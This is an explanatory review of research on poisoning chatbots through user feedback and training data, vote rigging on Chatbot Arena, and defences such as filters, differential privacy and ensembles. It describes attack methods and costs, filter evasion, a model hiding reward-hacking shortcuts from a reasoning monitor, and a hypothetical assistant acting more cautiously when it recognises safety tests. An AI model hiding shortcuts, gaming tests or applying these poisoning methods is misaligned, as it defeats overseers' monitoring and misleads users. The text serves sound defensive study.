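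Other researchers have found a similar gap. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the attacker supplied 10% of the DPO comparisons to try to make the model criticise AI whenever the subject came up. The trained models preferred the attacker's response in nearly all the poisoned pairs they were trained on, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

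Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of free-form solutions after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to override what it knows with a new claim. The insecure code switched off a security check that programmers often disable while testing, so the model had probably seen many examples of this before the attack.

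If this explanation is right, an attacker would find it hard to make a chatbot recommend an unknown software library, because the model would have to produce a name that hardly ever appeared in its training data. It would be easier to make the chatbot favour one well-known library over another. The changes that users can make most easily may therefore be the least noticeable, such as a worse default or a slight bias towards one company's products.

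The training method also made a large difference. With DPO, the unwanted choice appeared in 11% of list questions, measured relative to the untrained model, and in 5% of free-form answers. KTO had reached 65% on the list questions with the same data. Hillel and colleagues describe the two methods' effects as comparable, but their numbers don't support that. The attack is not unique to KTO, but the KTO results are a poor guide to how strong it would be with other training methods.

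The experiment also simplified how a company would collect feedback. The researchers assembled the poisoned ratings with software instead of gathering them through a live chatbot. They separately measured how often models would give the unwanted answers, and GPT-5 did so in 43% of attempts, which suggests that an attacker could still get answers to reward from a much stronger model. At that rate, collecting 100 of them would take about 230 attempts. But Hillel and colleagues didn't train GPT-5 on the results, so their tests don't show how a model of that size would respond.

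### When the number matters more than the share

100 examples among 10,000 can have a lot of influence on a model. This seems odd because many people expect a small group of attackers to lose influence as a product grows, much as a few dishonest voters matter less in a larger election.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a model during pretraining stays nearly constant as the model and its training data grow. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving larger models more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than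 the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example responses. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether they were mixed with 1,000 or 100,000 harmless ones. They got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo, using the OpenAI service that lets customers fine-tune their own copy.

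Training software works through the data in small batches and adjusts the weights after each one. More clean data means more batches, but it doesn't shrink the adjustment that a poisoned example causes. Clean examples could undo that adjustment later, but only if they push the model in the opposite direction. For example, training on a text about pasta does little to change what a model says about the stock market. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results, though they did not test it directly.

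This explanation also implies that proportions should matter when honest users rate answers to the same question. Suppose attackers give $n$ false ratings on one question. Honest users give $N$ ratings altogether, and a share $q$ of these concern that question and favour the correct answer. If every rating pushes equally hard, the attackers win when

$$n > qN.$$

Suppose attackers submit $n = 100$ ratings on a question that one honest rating in a thousand concerns. They outnumber the 10 honest ratings on that question in a product with 10,000 honest ratings overall, but lose to the 1,000 in a product with a million. If only one honest rating in a million concerns the question, the hostile ratings outnumber the honest ones 100 to 1 even in the product with a million.

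The formula is crude, because ratings on related questions affect each other, but it may explain why the experiments differ so much. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues needed 25% of the data because they wanted to make the model more harmful in general, and most of the other comparisons in their safety dataset trained it to do the opposite. Hillel and colleagues wanted to teach the model one specific claim that probably seldom appeared in their clean data. A trigger also helps the attacker because honest examples almost never contain it.

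Honest ratings would thus give a large product some protection on popular subjects and very little on obscure ones. A question about a small company, a minor politician or rarely used software might attract no honest ratings. None of these experiments tested this prediction by varying the number of honest ratings on the attacker's question.

The attackers' share of the votes also matters if a company trains on only some of its feedback. If it uses a random tenth of its votes, on average only 10 of the attackers' 100 votes are included. If the sample stayed the same size as the product grew, attackers would have to supply more votes to keep the same number in it.

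A mathematical analysis by Nika and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), it found that an attacker may need to add many comparisons to a fixed dataset to mislead the training. Nobody has shown that a constant number of malicious examples is enough in preference tuning, as Souly and colleagues did for pretraining, and their experiments did not include preference tuning.

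### How pretraining differs from preference tuning

Votes are less effective than web pages for teaching a model something new. An attacker who targets pretraining writes the text that the model learns to reproduce, while an ordinary user in preference tuning can only reward what the model already produces. Preference tuning also usually penalises large departures from the reference model.

However, attackers who use votes have an advantage in timing. Preference tuning comes near the end of training, whereas poisoned pretraining data has to survive every later stage. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining attacks did not survive later training. But in earlier work, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, and three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning and DPO, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*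 (2026).

Two studies from 2026 show that how well poisoning survives later training depends on the behaviour it teaches. In the first, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who can only post comments on websites. They estimated that about 0.13% of attempted comments would end up in a training set, so the attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. They then trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival. This text made the largest model favour the chosen company 19 percentage points more often before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, but under 3 points more often afterwards.

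In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent run a harmful command whenever it saw a trigger. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the model further with clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, a model with 4 billion weights ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts, compared with 13% for a model with 0.6 billion weights. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the larger models kept less of the poison. The different triggers may explain the opposite results, since ordinary instruction tuning covers comparisons between companies more often than it covers a particular file path.

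Hu and colleagues' results also show that the figure of 250 documents does not apply to every behaviour, though the number an attacker needs may stay roughly constant as a model grows. Their 0.1% amounted to about half a million documents. When they used 2,500 with a rarer trigger, the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in the matching run with half a million. So ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish was barely enough to teach a more complicated action.

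### Poison in more than one stage

Most poisoning studies test attacks on one stage of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both the fine-tuning examples and the comparisons used afterwards, aiming to make a model comply with harmful requests that contained an innocent-looking phrase.

Poisoned fine-tuning examples worked well at first, but a clean round of DPO or reinforcement learning reduced the attack's success to almost zero. A company that tested the model at this point would have concluded that the problem was gone. Poison in the comparisons could then bring the behaviour back:

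| Fine-tuning examples poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Harmful requests answered after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

These results are for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed number of poisoned examples between stages works better than putting them all in one. But the percentages are of datasets of different sizes, so the second and third rows don't involve the same number of poisoned examples, and both attacks were highly successful anyway.

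With a reward model, poisoning 5% of the comparisons alone had almost no effect, and the same was true of poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning examples alone. Doing both succeeded on the larger models but not on the smallest, so someone who tested each stage separately would have judged both to be safe.

This attacker was again more powerful than an ordinary user, with control over the prompts, the example responses and the labels. Someone who can only vote can influence the preference stage but normally not the fine-tuning examples. Such a person might strengthen something that another attacker had already put into the model, or that it had picked up by accident from web text. The two attacks would probably have to match, though. When Sanderson and colleagues gave each stage a different trigger, as uncoordinated attackers would, the later trigger dominated and the earlier one had little or no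 effect. They did not test poisoned web text together with poisoned votes, but they suggest studying pretraining and later stages together.

The order of training stages may also matter to companies. In a pipeline of fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning, a clean round of DPO largely suppressed the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data, and poisoned comparisons in the last stage could no longer restore it. Poison introduced during DPO was harder to remove and persisted through reinforcement learning.

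### What only developers could test

These experiments show that the attack is possible in principle, but not that anyone has used it successfully on a commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues told major providers about their findings, and acknowledge that they could not examine the companies' private safeguards. The lack of a documented case in this research is weak evidence that no attack has succeeded, because a company might not recognise or announce one.

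Outsiders can't estimate the risk well, since they don't know how many votes a company trains on, how much weight those votes carry or how many accounts one person could use. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes with several other rewards, which could weaken an attack considerably. An attacker would also have to get past any filters and the checks a model must pass before release.

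Hostile users have more influence when honest feedback is scarce. Love reactions on Meta's chatbot were so rare that 100 planted ones would equal the number from 100,000 ordinary messages. On an obscure subject, 100 could be more than honest users supply in months. For Cursor's five-hour loop, only Cursor could say how many accounts would have to accept the same kind of bad edit within one cycle to affect the next version.

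A developer could measure the risk without exposing the public to it. Staff would invent a harmless false claim, such as the existence of a new animal, and choose a harmless habit the model already has, such as preferring one of two common date formats. They would use test accounts to collect responses from the current model and vote for the ones they wanted. They would then add those votes to a copy of the company's real user feedback, train a model on the combined data using the normal process, and keep that model private.

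They could then repeat the test with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 planted votes, and with different amounts of honest feedback. Adding honest feedback on other subjects would weaken the attack if its success depended on the share of planted votes, but not if it depended on their number. Staff could also vary how many honest votes concerned the same question as the planted votes, to test whether popular subjects are safer. The main measure should be the model's answers to ordinary open questions, because those are what users see and where the published attacks have been least consistent.

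## Can filters and limits on influence contain bad feedback?

A company that trains on user feedback can check who is voting, screen what they submit and limit how much any one person can change. These defences make attacks harder, and some come with a mathematical guarantee. They help much less when honest users reward a flattering or wrong answer because they believe it, and one common defence can make that problem worse.

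### The price of an attack

The best cost estimates come from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The votes there produce a ranking of models and do not directly train anything, but the site also has to tell real opinions from planted ones. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with its developers and put the cost of an attack at

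$$C = \lceil N/m \rceil\, c_{\text{account}} + N\, c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions the attacker needs and $m$ is the number one account can take, so the attacker needs $\lceil N/m \rceil$ accounts ($N/m$ rounded up). Each account costs $c_{\text{account}}$ and each action $c_{\text{action}}$. The last term is the cost of a detector that recognises which answers the promoted model wrote. Huang and colleagues built detectors that were right more than 95% of the time for at most $440. Without defences, one account could take all the actions almost for free, so the whole attack would cost roughly $440.

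In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes, the fifth-ranked model needed 322 planted votes to rise one place and 3,127 to reach the top. The site chooses models at random, so the attacker would have to go through about 206,000 comparisons to cast 3,127 votes. With a limit of 100 comparisons per account, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts. Logins tied to a phone number or an existing social media profile make each account more expensive, and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated software) add a small cost to every action.

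Huang and colleagues also suggest ignoring repeated prompts, so that an attacker would have to prepare a detector for each new one. They estimate that this would cost about $2.20 per prompt, or more than $450,000 for 206,000 comparisons. But Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a single classifier to recognise 25 models, and it also worked on prompts outside its training data. An attacker with such a classifier would avoid most of that cost.

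Bot checks can also fail. In October 2024, Zhao, Rush and Goyal sent 100 automated queries to the live Chatbot Arena site and submitted a vote, getting past both of its bot-detection services (*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, 2024). Chatbot Arena has since worked on stronger checks, and its developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking when Huang and colleagues published their paper.

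Attacking an ordinary chatbot's training could be much cheaper. The attacker already knows which model wrote the answer, so they don't have to build a detector or waste time on other models. Hillel and colleagues' figures suggest that collecting 100 unwanted answers from GPT-5 would take about 230 attempts. If each account could make ten attempts and needed a $20 subscription, the attacker would need 23 accounts, costing $460. If the company counted only one rating per account on any subject, 100 ratings would require 100 accounts, costing $2,000. These prices are invented, but they suggest that a limit on each account matters more than a small charge per vote.

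Account checks depend on accounts being hard to obtain in bulk and on one person not being able to pass easily for many. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a rich attacker could hire real people. The checks also don't catch honest mistakes, because a real customer who has misjudged an answer passes every check.

### Attackers who vote like everyone else

Anomaly detection looks for accounts that behave differently from normal users. Huang and colleagues' version calculates how likely a normal user would be to cast the same votes as a given account. It then simulates many normal users and flags the account if no more than about 1% of them have voting records at least as unlikely.

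This caught attackers who voted at random in comparisons that didn't include the model they were promoting. It failed when attackers copied the public ranking in those comparisons, because their votes then looked normal. Huang and colleagues proposed publishing a slightly scrambled ranking, so anyone copying it would make recognisable mistakes. More scrambling caught more attackers but made the ranking less useful to everyone else.

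Min and colleagues tested several defences against a more efficient attack. All the models' scores depend on one another, so an attacker can promote a model by voting in any comparison, even one between two other models. With 20,000 planted votes, this attack raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in comparisons that included the promoted model.

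- **Blocking repetition.** The simplest attackers abstain whenever their model is absent. Suspending accounts after 100 identical choices in a row removed 80% of their gain, but attackers can avoid this by voting at random instead.
- **Flagging unusual voters.** Huang and colleagues' test worked against one version of the more efficient attack until the attacker made about a fifth of the votes normal. The detection rate then fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain.
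- **Discarding surprising votes.** Ignoring votes for a model that past results gave less than a 30% chance of winning still left the attacker with a gain of at least six places.

The last of these defences also discards honest votes. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the filter removes the honest quarter of votes that went the other way. A company that discarded user ratings that differed sharply from its reward model's predictions would likewise lose many of the corrections that make user feedback valuable, such as a complaint from the one customer who noticed that a formula fails on European dates.

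Some manipulation involves no false votes, so a search for dishonest voters would miss it. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) raised models' rankings by adding comparisons on prompts that favored those models. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the researchers added copies of real votes on Hungarian prompts. Adding as few as 500 prompts could change some models' rankings. Enthusiastic users could unintentionally skew a product's feedback in the same way by using it far more than others do for one kind of task.

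Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. But the attack also worked when they divided prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematical content, so an attacker could choose a category that the company hadn't thought to separate. Equal weights could also help attackers who target a small group. If Hungarian counts as much as English but gets a thousandth of the votes, each Hungarian vote has a thousand times the influence of an English one.

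Research on leaderboard manipulation found that the number of planted votes or prompts needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. It would be risky to expect size to give the same protection in training. A leaderboard score summarises all the votes on a model, whereas Souly and colleagues could plant a behaviour in pretraining with about 250 documents, regardless of the amount of clean text.

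### Filters that read the feedback

Content filters examine the conversation instead of the account. They can look for odd words, harmful instructions or near-duplicates. An AI judge can also reject examples that look manipulative, although in Williams and colleagues' experiments this sometimes led to subtler manipulation. These filters depend on bad examples looking different from good ones.

Even a good filter may let through enough hostile votes to matter. Suppose a million votes include 1,000 hostile ones, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly removing 5% of the honest ones. It discards 900 hostile votes and almost 50,000 honest ones. That leaves 100 hostile votes, the same number Hillel and colleagues used in one of their successful attacks, though they mixed theirs with only 10,000 clean examples.

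In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found an attack in which the individual examples hardly look different from clean ones. They had one model write short answers to ordinary requests while privately favouring a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then removed every answer that visibly referred to the target and trained other models on the rest. The remaining answers looked harmless, like "59°" for a temperature conversion, but the trained models often named the target when asked for their favourite country or president.

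The researchers then tried 11 defences on the data. They gave one AI judge a full description of the attack, including its target, and had another model reword every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after training on the resulting data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | Random tenth of data removed | Informed AI judge | Every answer reworded |
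|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Joseph Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

In the main tests, no filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. However, informed judges caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, where the examples contained something a reader could recognise. One classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped the Stalin attack but not the other three, and a company would rarely have such samples.

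This attacker had much more power than someone who clicks thumbs-up. In the main experiments, the attacker wrote every answer in the training set. The attack's strength depended on the share of answers that were poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. Few attackers could supply 40% of a popular chatbot's training data. Draganov and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or training on votes. The results are more worrying for a company that trains on text users supply, such as corrected answers.

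Filters can catch some of users' honest mistakes if they check facts as well as look for signs of an attack. For example, a filter can run a program that a user praised and find that it crashes. But it can't test marriage advice this way, and nothing looks suspicious about a sincere thumbs-up on flattering advice.

### A limit on what each person can change

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes defences that remove bad examples before training from those that reduce the effect of bad examples during training. Defences that remove bad examples have to recognise them first, but some that reduce their effect work without identifying anyone as an attacker.

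Differential privacy is the most precise way to do this. Researchers developed it to stop a published result from revealing whether any one person's data went into it, but a result that reveals little about each person is also one that each person can do little to change. Let $M$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of feedback that differ only in what one user contributed. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes $S$,

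$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the limit. When it is small, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is close to 1, so no single user can make any outcome much more likely.

Suppose $k$ users work together. Changing their feedback one person at a time multiplies the probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ at each step, so together they can multiply it by at most

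$$\underbrace{e^{\varepsilon}\times\cdots\times e^{\varepsilon}}_{k\text{ times}} = e^{k\varepsilon}.$$

| Colluding users | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 22,000 | $2.7\times10^{43}$ |

Suppose that, without any attack, a new model would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of learning to recommend a malicious library. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 100 colluding users could raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in 1,000, whatever they wrote. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the attack might still fail, but the formula allows any probability up to certainty.

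To train a model this way, software calculates how each user's feedback would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then adds the changes together, with enough random noise to hide any one person's share. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise for the same amount of data, so the model learns less from everyone. Practical methods usually allow a small probability that the limit fails, and this probability also grows with the size of the group.

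The limit applies to users whose feedback is correct as well as to attackers. If ten programmers report a real fault in an obscure library, then with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ they can raise the chance that the next model learns about it by at most 11%. Knowledge that only a few users have is one of the best reasons to collect feedback, and a limit strict enough to stop a small group of attackers also suppresses much of that knowledge. A company could still use such reports to find faults.

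Frequent updates weaken the protection. If one person's feedback enters every cycle of a five-hour loop, about 1,750 times a year, and each cycle has $\varepsilon = 0.01$, simple addition gives a yearly total of 17.5. More careful accounting gives a lower figure, but the total still rises with every release. The guarantee also applies per account, not per person, unless the company's account checks can link accounts that belong to the same person. Without that link, a person with 100 cheap accounts counts as 100 users.

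Differential privacy limits each person's influence equally, whether they are mistaken or malicious, but it does not correct a mistake that many people make. It is designed to hide individuals while preserving what large groups have in common, so a model can still learn to flatter if a million users reward flattery. A cap on the total weight of user approval, as in Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta, does limit the influence of a large group, but it limits accurate feedback as well as mistaken feedback.

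### A thousand models and a vote

In 2021, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a defence for classifiers, which are models that choose from a fixed list of answers. It works as follows:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of, say, 1,000 groups.
2. The company trains a separate model on each group.
3. When a question arrives, all 1,000 models answer it, and the most common answer wins.

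A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its group, so it can change at most one of the 1,000 votes. If the result is 700 to 300, each changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up, which cuts the lead of 400 by two. It would take 200 poisoned examples, each in a different group, to force a tie. The system therefore tolerates about 200, even if the attacker knows exactly how it works. In general, an answer is safe as long as the number of poisoned examples is less than

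$$\frac{n_1 - n_2}{2},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the two leading answers. A company could also assign all of an account's feedback to the same group. The limit would then be about 200 hostile accounts, however much feedback each one supplied.

Running 1,000 models for every answer would be impractical with a large language model. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 1,000 copies would need 140 terabytes. Using small adapters on one shared model would avoid most of the extra storage but not the extra computing. Each model would also learn from only a thousandth of the feedback. To protect against poisoned web text as well, the company would have to pretrain all 1,000 models separately.

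Counting votes is also awkward when the answers are paragraphs, since 1,000 models would seldom write the same one. The models could vote on each token, but they would all have to run at every step. The method suits reward models better, because choosing the better of two answers allows only two possible votes. A company might train ten small reward models on different users' feedback and use the majority's choice. But with ten models, an 8 to 2 result is certain to survive only two changed votes. The guarantee would also cover only the reward models' choices, not the behaviour of a language model trained on thousands of those choices.

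The method assumes that most of the groups contain mostly good feedback. If users everywhere prefer flattery, the model trained on each group will learn to prefer it too, and the models might vote 1,000 to 0 for a flattering answer. By the formula above, that answer would have the strongest possible protection against tampering.

### Why robust averaging can't remove a shared bias

Robust averaging is a simpler defence against extreme ratings. The company replaces the ordinary average with the median (the middle value) or a trimmed average, which drops the highest and lowest ratings before averaging the rest. This assumes that most ratings are good and that bad ones stand out.

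In these two invented cases, ten people rate a flattering answer on a scale of 1 to 10. The trimmed average drops the two highest and two lowest ratings.

| Who rates the answer | Deserved rating | Ordinary average | Median | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight careful users give 5, two attackers give 10 | 5 | 6.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Eight flattered users give 9, two who checked it give 3 | 3 | 7.8 | 9 | 9 |

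Robust averaging completely removes the attackers' influence in the first case. In the second, it treats the two people who checked the answer as outliers, so its result is further from the truth than the ordinary average.

More ratings would not help. Suppose each user's rating is

$$r_i = q + b + e_i,$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer, $b$ is a bias that users share and $e_i$ is an individual error that is zero on average. As the number of ratings grows, the individual errors cancel and the average approaches $q + b$. The company becomes more and more certain of the wrong number. If only some users share the bias, the ordinary average includes a fraction of it, but the median can include all of it once they are a majority.

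This worry is realistic because Cheng and colleagues' participants rated agreeable answers higher on average. To estimate the bias $b$, the company needs information other than the ratings, such as a test of whether the code works or the judgment of independent labellers who never saw the users' votes. It could then subtract $b$ from the ratings or, more simply, train on the independent judgments.

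### Penalising only the faults that show

A company that knows its users reward flattery might penalise it directly, for example by marking down answers that open with a compliment. This can make the model more honest, or it can teach the model to flatter people in ways the penalty doesn't cover.

Google saw something similar while studying the shortcuts that models take in reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to notice when they plan a shortcut. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives these results:

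| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less. It is less clear whether the penalty caused the 26% rise, since models can learn more shortcuts in any long training run.

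The effect may not be universal. Earlier studies disagree about how much reinforcement learning makes written reasoning less useful for monitoring, according to *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought*. Google's run also involved no user feedback. But Uesato and colleagues' apple-collecting program responded to a penalty in much the same way, by tampering too gradually to trigger the detector.

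The risk is greatest when a company uses the same detector to train a model and to decide whether the training worked, which is one reason a release gate needs private tests. To test for flattery, staff could describe the same quarrel to the model twice, once from each person's side, and check whether it tells both people they are right. If the model stops giving compliments but still agrees with both sides, the penalty has changed only the wording of its flattery.

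## Can safety testing keep up with a model that changes in use?

Even a release gate with good private tests checks only one set of weights. If the weights change afterwards, the results describe a model that people no longer use. This is a small problem when a company releases a few versions a year and tests each one, but a much bigger one when versions change within hours, as in Cursor's five-hour cycle, or when each user's copy of a model learns separately.

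### What a test result covers

In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing makes the evaluation meaningful because the model a government institute examines is the same one people later use.

Barez imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it and then keeps learning from its users. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for good reasons, so it gets better at exploiting them. Most people who object to a refusal also have a good reason, so CodeBot learns that giving way pleases users, and it refuses less often. It might also learn to recognise the formal questions typical of a safety test and answer them more cautiously. After six months, the evaluators'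 original report no longer describes how CodeBot behaves, even though nobody has attacked it.

These are thought experiments, but training is known to have unplanned side effects. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, cite a case in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. That was harmless, but probably nobody would have thought to test for it in advance.

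Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, argues that much of AI evaluation and alignment assumes a static model. If a model keeps changing, its model card, the document that reports its test results, goes out of date, and the company can't assume that the reinforcement learning it once used to align the model still works. Chan adds that this problem could delay the deployment of such models, which gives developers a commercial reason to solve it.

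In January 2026, Barez wrote that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the most advanced models. Cursor's Composer is an intermediate case, because evaluators have a fixed checkpoint but very little time to examine it.

### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers usually do safety training late, so that little can undo it before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this a last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning would remove it. A model that learns on the job goes through another stage of training, in which users supply the tasks and the model earns rewards for doing them well. The post compares this to people paid by the hour, who can become less honest about how they spend their time. Barez argues that the same numbers, the model's weights, hold both its skills and its refusals,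 and that nothing protects the refusals when the skills change.

Learning after deployment could also undo developers' earlier decisions. Some developers filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text, but a user could later teach that material to a continually learning model one example at a time. This would be harder to spot than a whole dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

How much this matters depends on how the model learns. The LessWrong post's main concern is changes that have no limit and that people can't read, which normally means changes to weights. If a model stores what it learns as text, staff can read the file and delete the bad parts. For models whose weights change, the post suggests adding a little training in good character before each new version is released, perhaps daily. Safety training would then come last again, at least until the next update. But in Williams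 and colleagues' therapy experiment, mixing safety examples into every round did little to reduce the harm, so a company would have to check that such training worked.

### Misbehaviour that appears only after an update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that black-box tests, in which the evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs, can fail to predict what the model will do after even one update.

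An invented example with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$. Model A has $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$, and model B has $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Both turn every input into itself, so no black-box test can tell them apart. Now train each for one step on a single example that says the answer to 1 should be 1.1. With a squared-error loss, $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$, and a step size of 0.1, the new weights are:

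$$\text{A: } 1.01 \times 1.01 \approx 1.02, \qquad \text{B: } 10.001 \times 0.2 \approx 2.00.$$

Model A moves slightly towards the target, while model B far overshoots it. This is because how much each weight changes depends on the other weight, and the outputs show only the product of the two.

Bakman and colleagues use the same trick with matrices. If part of a network computes $W_2W_1x$, they can replace $W_1$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2A^{-1}$ for any invertible matrix $A$. The model's answers stay exactly the same, but the next update has a different effect. They prove that, under mild conditions, someone can choose $A$ so that one training step on harmless data produces a forbidden answer. Even unlimited black-box testing therefore cannot certify that a model will stay safe after an update.

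They then built language models that behave this way. Let $L(\theta; D)$ be a loss that is low when a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answers in dataset $D$. They minimised

$$L(\theta;\,D_{\text{good}}) + L\big(\theta - \eta\nabla_\theta L(\theta;\,D_{\text{harmless}});\;D_{\text{bad}}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The first term trains the model to behave well now. The second trains it to behave badly after one step on 32 harmless examples, drawn from a general set of instructions and answers called Alpaca. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B, with "fragile" for the models trained this way. Dolly is another set of general instructions, and GSM8K contains mathematics problems.

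| Model | Data for the one update | Safe answers to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Private facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No update | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Alpaca | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Fragile | No update | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Fragile | Alpaca | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Fragile | Dolly | 22.3% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Fragile | GSM8K | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0% |

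The fragile models would have passed an ordinary safety check before release, when they had not yet been updated. The effect was weaker when the update data looked very different from Alpaca. With a step size ten times smaller, the researchers could not build a model that was safe before the update and unsafe after it.

The results for ordinary models matter more for everyday updates, and they are fairly reassuring. One training step hardly changed the ordinary Llama model. The ordinary Mistral-7B model's rate of safe answers to one set of harmful requests fell from 85.2% to 78.6% after a step on mathematics problems. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that normal training produces such extreme fragility, but they think milder versions may occur naturally. They cite earlier studies in which longer fine-tuning on harmless data weakened models' safety behaviour.

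The experiment is poor evidence that a chatbot's next update will make it dangerous, but it does mean a company can't assume that a model that passes safety tests today will still pass after learning from users. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model fragile is greatest for a company that builds its product on somebody else's model, because it did not see how that model was trained. Such a company could run trial updates on a private copy and then repeat its safety tests. The trial data would have to resemble real user feedback, since a trial on mathematics problems would have missed the fault shown in the table.

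### Testing every version

A company can test each new version before release, as Cursor does. This is feasible with one shared model, but a five-hour cycle means about 1,750 rounds of testing a year. Suppose the company runs 50 independent tests on each version, and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. Even if nothing is wrong, at least one alarm will go off in about 40% of cycles, or nearly 700 times a year. The company can stop the training loop to investigate each time, or it can raise the threshold for an alarm and miss more real faults.

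Finding rare faults takes many test conversations. If a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations of some kind, evaluators need about 30,000 such conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Faster testing also doesn't help with problems nobody thought to measure. For example, OpenAI released its GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy.

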